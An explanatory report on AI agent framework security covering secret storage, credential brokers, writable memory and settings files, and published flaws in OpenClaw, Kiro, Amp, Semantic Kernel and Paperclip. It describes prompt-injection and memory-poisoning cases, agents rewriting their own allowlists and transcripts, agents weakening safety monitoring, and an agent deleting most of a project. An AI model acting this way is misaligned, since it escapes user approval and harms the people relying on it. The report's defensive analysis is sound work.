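The Register complained that OpenClaw's secrets store is unencrypted, according to the summary in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The complaint probably still applies, since the project's current documentation gives no sign of a change. OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes the store as a database file that only its owner's account can read. It says the store is not a hardware security module (a device built to hold keys) and directs users who need stronger protection to external vaults.

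The criticism matters most for stolen disks and copied backups, because anyone who obtains the database from an unencrypted backup can read every secret in it, including those marked as protected. Encrypting the file would do little against a misled agent if the agent could also reach the decryption key. File permissions don't keep out an agent running commands outside a sandbox either, since it normally uses the same account as the gateway. According to OpenClaw, references do not stop such an agent from reading files, so the sandbox has to do this, but sandboxing is off by default.

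### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate program that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf without showing it to the agent. OpenClaw has one, called the secret egress proxy, but it is off by default.

Suppose a user has stored the key for a translation service and listed that service's address as the only place OpenClaw may send it. With the proxy on, a request works as follows:

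1. The agent starts a command to translate a document. OpenClaw gives the command a placeholder for the key and a temporary password for the proxy.
2. The command sends its request to the proxy, with the placeholder where the key should be.
3. The proxy checks the temporary password, confirms that the placeholder belongs to this command and compares the destination with the user's list.
4. If everything matches, the proxy inserts the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. Otherwise, it refuses.
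5. When the command finishes, OpenClaw cancels its access to the proxy.

If an injected instruction tells the agent to send the key to an attacker's server, the proxy blocks the request because the address is not on the list. A command that bypassed the proxy and connected to the server directly would have only the placeholder, which is useless outside the gateway.

The proxy protects only stored secrets, so by default a command can still send the user's photos or tax records anywhere. A user can restrict all traffic to listed addresses, but OpenClaw acknowledges that this only works for programs that follow the proxy settings. A permitted service could also repeat the key in its reply, which would reveal it to the agent. If the user replaces a key or removes an address from the list, commands already running in the background keep their old access until they stop.

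A more awkward limitation is that the proxy doesn't work with OpenClaw's sandbox. Sandboxed commands receive neither the placeholders nor access to the proxy, so they can't use protected secrets at all. To use those secrets, the agent has to run commands directly on the gateway's machine, where it may also be able to open the store's database and bypass the proxy. The two protections would be much stronger together, because the sandbox keeps the agent from reaching the database.

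OpenClaw does combine them in a narrower case. Its Crabbox plugin lets a program on a rented remote Linux machine call a model while the key stays on the user's own computer. Hermes Agent, a rival framework, has a more general arrangement, which Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* calls a "credential-injection firewall". Hermes's tools can run in a container with only placeholder credentials, while a proxy outside the container adds the real ones. According to OpenClaw's comparison of the two designs, neither proxy replaces process and network isolation.

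Even a perfectly isolated broker can't determine whether a valid request is harmful. If an agent has permission to send email, a malicious web page could cause it to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The broker would still add the token, because the request is valid and goes to the correct mail service. This is better for the user than a stolen token, because the attacker has to keep working through the agent and loses access when the user stops it, though the emails may already have been forwarded by then.

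### Short-lived and narrow tokens

An ordinary API key is a bearer secret, meaning anyone with a copy can use it from any computer. Many last for years and give access to a whole account. A service can reduce the harm from a stolen copy by issuing tokens that expire soon and permit only a few actions.

For example, an agent that needs to read one project's code could get a token in these steps:

1. The framework identifies itself to the service that issues tokens and asks for read access to that project.
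2. The service checks whether the user has allowed this.
3. It issues a token that can read the project's code for ten minutes.
4. The framework uses the token and has to request another when it expires.

If malware copies the token and the attacker tries to use it the next day, it will have expired. A short lifetime helps much less against automated theft, since a program can use a stolen token within seconds. The narrow permission still helps, because the thief can read only one project and can't change it.

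The arrangement also depends on how the framework proves its identity in the first step. Many services give the framework a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If both tokens are in the same plaintext file, a thief can take the refresh token and keep getting new access tokens. One Google Workspace skill that Chen and colleagues examined printed both tokens into the model's input.

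DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", also protects against the use of copied tokens. The service ties each token to a private key held by the framework, and every request must include a fresh signature made with that key, which a thief with only the token can't produce. But if the private key is in a file next to the token, the thief can copy both.

### Keys that can't leave the hardware

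Many computers and phones have a security chip that can create a private key and sign messages with it but will not release the key. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, can use these chips. The site sends a random challenge, the user confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. The browser also prevents a key created for one site from being used on another, so a fake bank website can't obtain a valid login for the real one.

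An agent working overnight can't provide a fingerprint. Ganesan therefore proposes an "agent authenticator", a separate program that gives agents something similar:

1. The authenticator creates a key in the security chip for one agent and one service.
2. The user signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the actions the agent may take, when the permission expires and which actions need fresh approval.
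3. When the agent connects to the service, the framework reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't supply a false one.
4. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate and, if necessary, sends the user's phone a description to approve. The chip then signs the service's challenge.
5. The service checks the signature and the mandate before issuing a short-lived token tied to the same key.

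Ganesan expects this design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the earlier table and limited the damage from the other two. Malicious packages like those in the Nx attack would have found no reusable keys on disk. The Shai-Hulud worm could not have published from another machine, and each new release would have needed a person's approval. These are informal judgements about a design that nobody has fully built, so nobody has measured how well it works or whether people would tolerate using it. Services would also need to accept the new kind of login, although Ganesan designed it to work with existing standards.

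A hardware key stops malware from copying the key, but malware on the user's own machine can still request signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to refuse any program that the framework did not launch, but most desktop operating systems can't reliably prove which program made a request. Malware with administrator rights could bypass the check entirely. Fresh approval on a phone would help with the most serious actions, but only if the user reads the request, and testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

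The mandate also has to allow whatever the task requires. If a user asks an agent to maintain a private project and a public one, the mandate must cover both. A malicious post in the public project could then persuade the agent to copy private code into the public project. The chip would sign each request correctly, and the service would accept it. To prevent this, the user would have to limit how the agent can combine the two permissions, for example by using a separate agent for each project.

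## What follows when an agent can rewrite its own instructions and settings?

Better key storage limits what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't protect the instructions an agent follows. OpenClaw keeps many of those instructions in text files that the agent can edit. More seriously, some coding agents have been able to edit the settings that determine which actions need approval.

### How OpenClaw assembles its system prompt

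According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, OpenClaw's code generates part of the system prompt, including guidance on using tools and a short safety reminder, then adds the contents of several workspace files. The example lines in this table are invented.

| File | What it contains | A line it might include |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Working rules and some memory | Ask before emailing anyone new |
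| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Be brief and don't flatter |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style | Your name is Pip |
| USER.md | A profile of the user | Prefers trains to flights |
| TOOLS.md | Notes about local tools | The upstairs printer only takes A4 |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Tasks to check regularly | Look for emails from the school |
| MEMORY.md | A long-term summary | The kitchen is being repainted in May |

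A new workspace also has a file of first-run instructions, which disappears after setup. Daily notes go in a separate folder. OpenClaw normally leaves them out of the prompt and lets the model search them, but after a reset, a session can start with the most recent notes in the prompt.

OpenClaw has since begun to retire HEARTBEAT.md, the file that McCauley and colleagues changed in their demonstration. OpenClaw's newer documentation describes importing the file's contents into a scheduled job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. This removes one editable file from the prompt, but an agent that can edit the job could still change its own recurring tasks.

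By default, OpenClaw includes in the prompt at most 12,000 characters from any one file and 60,000 in total. It shortens the prompt's copy of a file that is too long and leaves the original on disk unchanged. An agent that keeps adding notes to a file can therefore push some of the text out of the prompt without deleting anything. OpenClaw can insert a warning when this happens.

### Why one changed line can outlast its conversation

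Suppose a user who is going on leave tells the agent to send this week's meeting summaries to a colleague, Priya. The agent writes in MEMORY.md that Priya should get the meeting summaries, but leaves out "this week". The conversation ends, and the model retains nothing from it. A month later, OpenClaw copies the file into a new prompt, and the agent sends Priya the summary of a meeting about Priya's salary.

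Nobody attacked this agent, and the model in the later session made no obvious mistake. It followed a line in its system prompt that didn't show who had written it or why. The user could have typed the same line, the agent could have added it after misunderstanding a request, or a web page could have planted it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that relied on the same property. Instructions in an untrusted document or website could get into the app's "Memories" feature and make the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker. The paper classifies this partly as a failure of tamper resistance, because untrusted text had changed data that the app treated as the user's own preferences.

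The effect of a changed line also depends on which file it is in. OpenClaw gives sub-agents only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, so a bad working rule in either file reaches every sub-agent, while the line about Priya in MEMORY.md does not. It is less clear when an edit takes effect. The May documentation says that OpenClaw adds the files on every turn, while the documentation shipped with OpenClaw in June says it adds them on the first turn of a new session. If OpenClaw rereads them on every turn, an edit could take effect within the same conversation.

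### The case for writable files

If an agent could not write to files, its user would have to repeat every preference in every session. Long jobs would also be difficult. For example, an agent asking twelve suppliers for quotes needs to end each session with a record of which ones have answered.

Agents can also correct their own instructions. If a skill for downloading bank statements stops working because the bank has moved a button, the agent can find the new button and update the skill, so that the next session starts with working instructions.

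Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from a research group at Northeastern University, describes the files as a plain-text scaffold that the agent can read, edit and extend without compiling or installing anything. Plain text also helps the user, who can open MEMORY.md, see the line about Priya and delete it. A preference that the developer had trained into the model would be harder to correct.

These benefits don't require every file to be writable. An agent can remember that its user prefers trains without being able to change the rule about emailing strangers. But users also like to change rules by chatting. Someone who tells the agent to ask before booking anything probably expects it to save that rule, which a locked rules file would prevent.

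### How well does W^X fit?

McCauley and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's design breaks W^X, the rule that nothing may be modifiable while it is executing. They criticize skills and tools for the same reason, since OpenClaw also loads these from the workspace. The comparison fits working rules well because the agent follows them much as a processor follows code.

It works less well for memory, because facts can steer an agent too. An agent ordering lunch should treat the fact "The user is allergic to nuts" much like the instruction "never order nuts". A rule against writing anything that might influence later behavior would forbid all useful memory. Instructions and memory also mix easily. OpenClaw, for example, describes AGENTS.md as a file for both operating instructions and "memory".

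The literal rule is also too weak for agents. W^X allows a program to write code and then run it, as long as the memory is never writable and executable at the same time. Web browsers can compile a page's JavaScript into machine code this way. An agent could follow the same rule by saving notes only at the end of a session and loading them only at the start of the next, but the line about Priya would still get through. A useful version of the rule would require a person or program outside the agent to approve each draft note before it enters the next prompt.

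Even on ordinary computers, W^X does not stop every attack, because an attacker can sometimes misuse code already in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes a similar limit for agents, which can act on false data without following any planted instruction. If a note contains the wrong account number for the user's landlord, an agent that pays the rent exactly as the user asked will send the money to the wrong person.

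The paper also compares agents with web browsers, which is probably a closer match. A browser loads new scripts as the user visits different sites, but it tracks the address each script came from and can restrict what the script does. An agent also picks up new instructions as it works, but it usually has no reliable record of where they came from and no reliable way to give them less authority than the user's own instructions.

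However, notes do not always determine what an agent does. In one experiment, Li and colleagues put a false date in a file and gave agents tasks that depended on the date, such as deciding whether to renew a certificate. The false date changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. An agent has no similar way to check its user's wishes, so it would have had more trouble discovering that the line about Priya was out of date.

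### Notes and resumed sessions in three coding agents

The same design exists outside OpenClaw. Li and colleagues had Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI save text to a memory file, and all three loaded that text into the model's input in the next session. They scripted the tool calls, so the test shows what the frameworks load but doesn't measure how strongly a model would follow the text.

An agent can also undo a user's correction by accident. If the user deletes the line about Priya in a text editor while the agent is working from an older copy of the file, the line comes back when the agent saves its copy. Claude Code's file-writing tool refuses to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent read it. The equivalent tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI do not, and a command can overwrite the file in all three. In tests with a real model, the newer edit survived all 99 valid runs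 because the model reread the file or only added to it. In most cases, then, only the model's behavior protects the user's edit.

Text can also persist through saved sessions. When a user resumes a session, the framework reloads the saved transcript. Li and colleagues added a record to saved transcripts, and all three frameworks loaded it as a message from the user, in eight of eight runs each. The frameworks ignored records in the wrong format but did not check whether the user had sent the message.

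Altering a transcript requires write access to the user's files, so Li and colleagues do not call it an exploit. But the agent often has that access. In the mode that skips approval, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI could not, but only because a command filter meant for another purpose blocked the attempt. An altered transcript can also mislead someone who later uses it to check what the agent did.

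In these tests, resuming a session did not restore its earlier permission mode. If a user had turned off approval prompts for a quick job, reopening the session alone would not turn them off again. This is a sensible limit, and it shows that a framework can restore a conversation without restoring the permissions that went with it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could edit their own settings. All three could write to their settings files in the mode that skips approval, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that automatically accepts only file edits. Each test gave the same result in all five runs. The tests showed that the files were writable, but not that the frameworks adopted the changes. A framework might ignore them until it restarts or apply a stricter rule from elsewhere.

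### Why writable permissions are worse

A changed instruction makes the model more likely to request an action, but an approval gate or a sandbox can still stop that action. If the agent can also change its permission settings, it may be able to remove the gate. Had OpenClaw been required to ask before sending email, the user could have noticed Priya's name on the salary summary, but an agent that could edit that requirement might never have asked.

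An agent can make such a change without an attacker's involvement. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

In 2025, Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp could add commands to its own allowlist. *Amp Code*, an article on the security research blog Embrace The Red, explains that Amp kept the allowlist in the user's settings file for the VS Code editor, which also listed the MCP servers that Amp could start. An agent confined to the project folder could not have changed this file, but Amp could write files outside that folder without approval. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days of the report, though the article does not explain how.

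Amazon Web Services (AWS) has fixed similar flaws in Kiro, its code editor with a built-in agent, at least three times, first in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* recommended that Kiro ask the developer before writing files, and that sensitive settings such as the command allowlist move from the workspace to the user's profile. Amp's flaw shows why moving the settings would not be enough if the agent could still write files without asking.

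Two separate groups then reported further Kiro flaws in February 2026. One of the flaws is listed as CVE-2026-10591 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) explains that Kiro's file-writing tool had too few restrictions on files that can cause commands to run. One such file is a VS Code task file, which can make the editor run a command whenever someone opens the project. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, who found the flaw, report in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (2026) that Kiro could change this file without approval. Version 0.11 fixed the flaw by requiring the user's explicit approval.

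Kiro asked users whether they trusted a project folder before it ran the folder's tasks, but Kalendarov and colleagues point out that it asked only once, so later changes to the task file caused no new warning. Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about remembering old permission checks applies closely here, because the user had trusted the folder's contents as they were when Kiro asked.

The other flaw involved the file that lists Kiro's MCP servers. Each entry includes the command that starts a server, so anyone who can add an entry can run a program. In *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, Fishbein (2026) found that Kiro's agent could edit this file without approval and that Kiro reloaded it automatically. Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up asking about the change, but it reloaded the file whatever the user answered. AWS fixed the flaw without assigning it a CVE number, and Fishbein confirmed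 the fix in version 0.11.130.

A developer who protects only the file called "permissions" can easily miss the task file and the server list, because neither looks like a permission setting. Lists of forbidden targets usually have this weakness, and each new feature that reads a file and runs something may add another file to protect. GitHub Copilot, whose flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-53773, could also write to workspace files without approval, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*.

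OpenClaw blocks agents from using its gateway configuration tool to change the two settings that control command approval, and its July documentation still describes this restriction. But according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, tools can reach files outside the workspace unless sandboxing is on. An unsandboxed command running under the user's account can therefore probably edit the same settings on disk. The restriction matters mainly to people who have turned approval prompts on, since they are off by default.

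### How Kiro now grades its files

Kiro's current rules treat settings more strictly than instructions. Kiro's *Permissions* describes three levels of protection for the folders that control the agent:

| What the agent wants to change | In a workspace the user has not trusted | In a trusted workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and other settings | Refuse | Refuse |
| Custom agents, workflows and hooks | Ask | Ask |
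| Project instructions and skills | Ask | Follow the user's rules |

The refused group includes the folder with the server list from Fishbein's report. Kiro builds these refusals into the program, so no setting can remove them. It also stores each user's permission rules and trust decisions outside the project, so a downloaded project can't mark itself as trusted. Until the user trusts a workspace, the agent can read its saved memories but can't change them.

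This is a reasonable compromise. An agent can still improve a skill in a trusted project, and the user can choose whether it has to ask first. But if the user lets the agent make such edits without asking, a planted instruction can still reach later sessions. A very broad rule for file writing can also remove some of the approval requests, but not the refusals.

Kiro's file rules also limit what commands can write, but only when its local sandbox is on. Without the sandbox, commands follow their own rules, so a command the user has already approved might change a file that the file tool is not allowed to change. When Kiro runs without a person present, it also skips the trust question and loads the project's configuration.

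### What the remedies cost

McCauley and colleagues recommend a separation that the agent cannot bypass, along with user approval for changes to the system prompt, skills and tools. Developers could build this in several ways, but each makes the agent a little less convenient.

File ownership is the most direct protection. One account owns the working rules, and the agent runs under another account that can read them but not change them. The operating system blocks every attempt to edit them, whether through the file tool or a command. The agent must not control the folder either, because on many systems a program that can write to a folder can replace the files in it. OpenClaw gives new memory files private permissions by default, but these keep out only other accounts, not an agent running as the owner.

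Locking the files stops the agent from saving a new working rule when the user asks for one in chat. The user has to edit the files in a text editor or in OpenClaw's control interface, which shows a preview. This takes perhaps a minute at a desk but is much more annoying for someone who talks to the agent only through WhatsApp.

A read-only mount has a similar effect inside a sandbox, letting the agent read a folder but not write to it. The mount protects files only from tools that run inside the sandbox, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. OpenClaw also keeps rules, memory and ordinary work in one workspace, so mounting the whole folder read-only would stop the agent from saving a summary or updating its memory. The developers would first need to separate the files the agent should be able to change from those it shouldn't.

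Users who want the agent to keep suggesting improvements could instead approve each change after seeing the old and new text side by side. Kiro's *Privacy and security* describes a "supervised" mode in which the user accepts or rejects the agent's edits after it finishes its turn. Kiro has already written the edits to disk by then, and it restores the old version if the user rejects them. Reviewing edits after they are written is fine for an essay but too late for a settings file that takes effect immediately, so Kiro asks before writing to any file on a protected list.

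Approval fatigue can weaken this kind of review, although a one-line edit is easier to read than a long command. A user who had just asked the agent to send summaries to Priya might still approve a line saying so without noticing that it has no end date. The review would be more useful if it also showed which message or web page led to the change.

Digital signatures can show that a file has not changed since the holder of a private key signed it. A framework could refuse to load a skill, a rules file or a saved session without a valid signature. Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, noted in February that OpenClaw did not require signatures for plugins and recommended them for serious use. Signatures suit software from a known publisher, which changes only with each release, but are awkward for a memory file that changes ten times a day, because someone has to sign every version.

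If the agent can sign its own notes, a signature proves only that the agent wrote them, and it did write the line about Priya. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that authentication establishes where something came from but not whether it is safe. Signing would be more useful for saved sessions. If a framework signed each of the user's messages with a key the agent couldn't reach, it could detect the added records in Li and colleagues' test.

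Keeping a version history places almost no limits on what the agent can do. If Git, a common version-control program, is installed, OpenClaw sets up new workspaces as Git repositories, and it recommends a private backup. A user who finds the line about Priya can then see when it appeared and restore the earlier file, if someone saved a version before the change. The history does not prevent the first bad action, and restoring a file does not retrieve a sent email. The agent can also edit a history stored in its own workspace, so the backup should be somewhere the agent can't rewrite. The history also reduces privacy because it keeps personal details that the user later deletes from the notes.

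Keeping policy outside the workspace creates a different problem, mainly for teams. When permission rules are stored in a project, everyone who downloads it gets the same rules, and colleagues can review changes to them. If each user keeps their own rules instead, the team needs another way to distribute them, and a new member may start with the wrong ones. Moving permissions out of the workspace is probably still worthwhile, provided that the framework also blocks the agent from writing to the new location.

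None of these locks solves the problem for memory, which has to stay writable to be useful. Li and colleagues suggest recording where each note came from, limiting it to a particular task, and deleting its copies when it is deleted. A note tied to the user's week of leave would have stopped applying before the salary meeting. But the agent would also stop applying some notes its user wanted it to keep, such as a preference for trains mentioned while planning a single trip.

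## How common are these flaws in other frameworks, and what harm have they done?

Researchers have found weaknesses like those in OpenClaw, Amp and Kiro in most of the agents they examined, including commercial ones that had been through formal reviews, so these three products probably weren't designed unusually carelessly. It is much less clear how much harm these weaknesses have done.

### Which protections do other agents have?

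*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares the default protections of six coding agents:

| Agent | Edit a file in the project | Use a file outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | On |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | Optional |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | None |
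| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse | Optional |

The file rules cover only the built-in file tools, so a command may get around them. Claude Code's first entry may be out of date, since auto mode lets it edit project files without asking. Codex CLI and Cursor are the only two that turn on a sandbox by default, and both can offer to rerun a failed command without it. OpenClaw's lack of a default sandbox is therefore fairly common, but it is more unusual in running commands with neither a prompt nor a reviewer.

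Li and colleagues used a broader checklist of 116 operating-system mechanisms, sorted into 19 groups. They rated 11 as carried over intact, 65 as missing, and 26 as degraded, or present but weakly protected. The other 14 exist in a changed form. For example, resuming a session restores its text but not the state of its running programs. Li and colleagues also list nine problems that are new with agents, such as relying on tokens, a resource that costs money with each use.

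Most of the gaps are in protections. All six mechanisms for limiting resource use were missing, as were five of the six for controlling networks. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections. These four separate the agent from the rest of the computer but don't separate one part of the agent's work from another.

Using a general checklist also revealed a gap missing from lists of known attacks. Ordinary programs can't change an operating system's clock, but an agent may learn the time from text. In all 15 runs of one test, the agents accepted a false time returned by a tool. An agent told to leave a system alone until Monday could therefore start work on Saturday.

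The totals are less certain than they look, because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on Li and colleagues' analysis of documentation and design. They counted a mechanism as missing when they found no counterpart. Their experiments changed two of the 25 verdicts they tested, and they calculate that at the same error rate, at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing. But they chose those 25 because documents could not settle them, so the error rate for the rest could be different. The count also gives every mechanism equal weight, although for most users a missing debugger would matter much less than a missing limit on what a stranger's text can make the agent do.

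### What can 470 advisories show?

A security advisory is a notice that describes a vulnerability in a piece of software. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted the 470 advisories that people filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the software they affected:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
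|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% |
| Other tools, such as files and the browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's input | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of the 77 advisories about command policy, which covers the allowlist and stored approvals, share a cause. OpenClaw tried to work out what a command would do from its text, but the program that runs the command can interpret that text differently, and one program can start another. In February, OpenClaw's developers fixed three bypasses of this kind in three days, each as a separate bug.

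Thirteen advisories covered the same mistake in OpenClaw's messaging channels, which checked a sender's display name or username against the list of people allowed to give the agent orders. On many services people can change these names, so a stranger could take the name of someone on the list. The developers had tested this feature, and the tests passed because matching by name worked as intended. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

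Minor flaws can also be dangerous in combination. One group of fixes addressed a tool call that could send the gateway's login token to an outside address, and a rule that let anyone with that token rewrite the list of approved commands. Together, these flaws could have given an attacker control of the machine, although none of the advisories was rated critical.

The advisory count is good evidence of where researchers found bugs, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous OpenClaw is compared with other frameworks. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, and another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, when OpenClaw was attracting a great deal of attention. A framework with five advisories might be safer, or researchers might not have looked for bugs in it. Each category's share of the advisories is unreliable for the same reason. Command policy's share fell from 24.2%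 in a February snapshot to 16.4% in April, even though its number of advisories rose from 46 to 77.

Advisories also leave out most design flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers don't regard running commands without approval as a vulnerability, so the 77 advisories don't include the default that let HiddenLayer's command run. They mostly describe ways around an approval gate or allowlist, which matter only to users who have one switched on. The figure for the model's input is probably low because the maintainers close reports of prompt injection that doesn't get past some other boundary.

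### Tests of commercial and hardened agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests from 2025, both of which ended with IBM researchers breaking into proprietary agent products. The paper does not name the products.

One product analysed bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. Its developers had limited the agent to an allowlist of commands it often used in benchmark tests. At least two of the permitted programs could start other programs through little-known features, so the testers could run whatever they wanted. The agent's container was also poorly isolated and could reach stored copies of other customers' projects.

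The developers relied on user approval as a safeguard, and they treated tagging a bug report for the agent as consent to everything it did next. But a report can contain text that GitHub hides from human readers and the agent still receives. The user was approving actions the agent had not yet chosen, based on a report they could not fully see.

The other product let customers build their own chatbots and ran the customers' code on the company's servers. It did not restrict outgoing connections, and files from one session could remain accessible to later users. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway, and no other part of the system had to act on the warning.

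Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, especially since penetration testers look for any single way in. They do show that internal review can miss such faults. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026 and found a wide range of protections, but the rules were spread across so many levels that users could easily misconfigure them.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hardened versions of OpenClaw are more secure. NemoClaw runs the gateway and the tools as separate users. SeClaw adds a sandbox and checks on skills, memory and data flows, and removes some features. The researchers ran 406 attack tasks on each platform with five models. They planted marked fake credentials in a fresh container and looked for them in nine places, including messages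 and logs. Other tasks tested whether a planted note survived a restart or whether a document could change the agent's decision.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average attack success | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

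SeClaw made GPT-5.4 much more resistant to the attacks but barely changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which already resisted most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to planted documents on SeClaw, with attack success rising from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues think SeClaw's more structured tools were partly responsible, because the model filled required fields with real credentials that it had previously left out.

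Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, regardless of the model, because a plugin's code runs inside the gateway without passing through the model. These attacks always failed on SeClaw, which does not load plugins bundled with skills. This also removes a way for users to extend their agents. SeClaw's memory checks restrict users less, but they lowered the success rate of the memory attacks they target by only about one percentage point.

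These percentages are shares of attacks that researchers designed to succeed, so a user's chance of harm on an ordinary day is far lower. The tests also used older models, and current ones should resist more of the planted instructions, though better models would not change the plugin result. The OpenClaw version dates from March, before its developers turned approval prompts off, so the figures don't measure the effect of that decision.

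### Is the framework at fault, or the developer?

Many frameworks are toolkits that developers use to build their own agents, which makes responsibility for flaws harder to assign. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant in two of them, CrewAI and AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools for both versions. The team then ran nine attacks on each, with aims such as reading another customer's records, reaching a private network and stealing a cloud access token.

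Unit 42 found that most of the weaknesses had little to do with the choice of framework. It blamed insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools, and stressed that neither framework is itself vulnerable. This is clearly right for some attacks. If a database tool returns any customer's records without checking who is asking, the tool's developer has made a mistake that no framework could easily correct.

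But two frameworks would also give the same result if both lacked the same protection. The test used CrewAI's own ready-made web-reading tool, which could reach any address, including private ones. A developer could have restricted it, but CrewAI could also have blocked private addresses by default. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would put that work on the framework, since its maintainers can do it once for everyone.

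Some flaws are plainly the framework's. In May, Microsoft (2026) disclosed two in Semantic Kernel, its open-source toolkit for building agents:

- **Search filter (Python):** The default search tool inserted a value chosen by the model, such as a city name, into a line of program code and ran it. A prompt injection could therefore supply code instead of a city. Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and blocked a list of forbidden terms, but the list was incomplete. Version 1.39.4 permits only certain kinds of expression and function.
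- **File transfer (.NET):** Semantic Kernel could run code in a cloud sandbox and copy the results to the user's machine. Its developers accidentally offered the copying function to the model as a tool, and nothing checked where the model chose to put the file. Version 1.71.0 withdrew the tool and added a check on file locations for developers who call the function themselves.

Microsoft attributes both flaws to the design of the agent and its tools, and says the models worked as intended. The accidental tool looks more like an ordinary coding bug, but its consequences were severe because the design let one mislabelled function defeat the sandbox.

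Paperclip is an open-source platform for managing teams of agents. Layani (2026) explains in *Breaking the Paperclip* that an agent's configuration file can name commands for the server to run, so importing a file amounts to installing a program. Only administrators could create a new "company" of agents directly, but anyone could sign up, approve their own credential and import one, which had the same effect. Other parts of Paperclip exposed data because developers had to add a separate permission check to each route into the server and had forgotten some of them.

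Agents could also change their own configuration, including a command that the server later ran, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41208*. Amp and Kiro had a similar weakness, but in Paperclip someone with an agent's credential could use it to take control of the whole server. Paperclip fixed all of these flaws in version 2026.416.0. Field Effect, a security company, dates the release to 16 April, almost four months before Layani published the details.

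Several of these products wrongly trusted requests that appeared to come from the user's own computer. In its local mode, Paperclip treated any request from the same computer as coming from its user, although a malicious web page can make the user's browser send such requests. In June, Microsoft (2026) found a related problem in AutoGen Studio, an interface for building AutoGen agents, and fixed it before the affected feature reached the standard package. Early versions of OpenClaw also let some outside traffic pass as local. Trusting local requests was reasonable for ordinary desktop software, but it is unsafe when the same machine runs an agent or browser that opens strangers' pages.

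### Harm caused by attackers

Attackers have stolen credentials from developers' machines and from at least one OpenClaw user. They have also published malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 such skills, which doesn't show how many people installed them.

Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill that claimed to provide financial data. Its instructions led the agent to tell the user that a helper program was necessary, and the program was malware. The user ran the program themselves, so OpenClaw's command policy did not apply and approval prompts would not have helped. Useful protection would have been a check on the skill before it reached the marketplace, or a clear sign that the advice came from a stranger.

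Attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* reports that attackers exploited a bug in Langflow, another tool for building agents, within 20 hours. Field Effect notes that Metasploit, a common penetration-testing toolkit, has a ready-made module for the most serious Paperclip flaw. The module makes unpatched servers easier to attack, but it is not evidence that anyone has attacked them.

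### Harm with no attacker

Agents also do damage during ordinary tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 205 are GitHub issues. The researchers classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. A wrong action by the model was a factor in 130 reports, and prompt injection in 21. Of the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% involved irreversible losses.

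Some of these cases began with a sensible request. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, but this setting permitted all deletions. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

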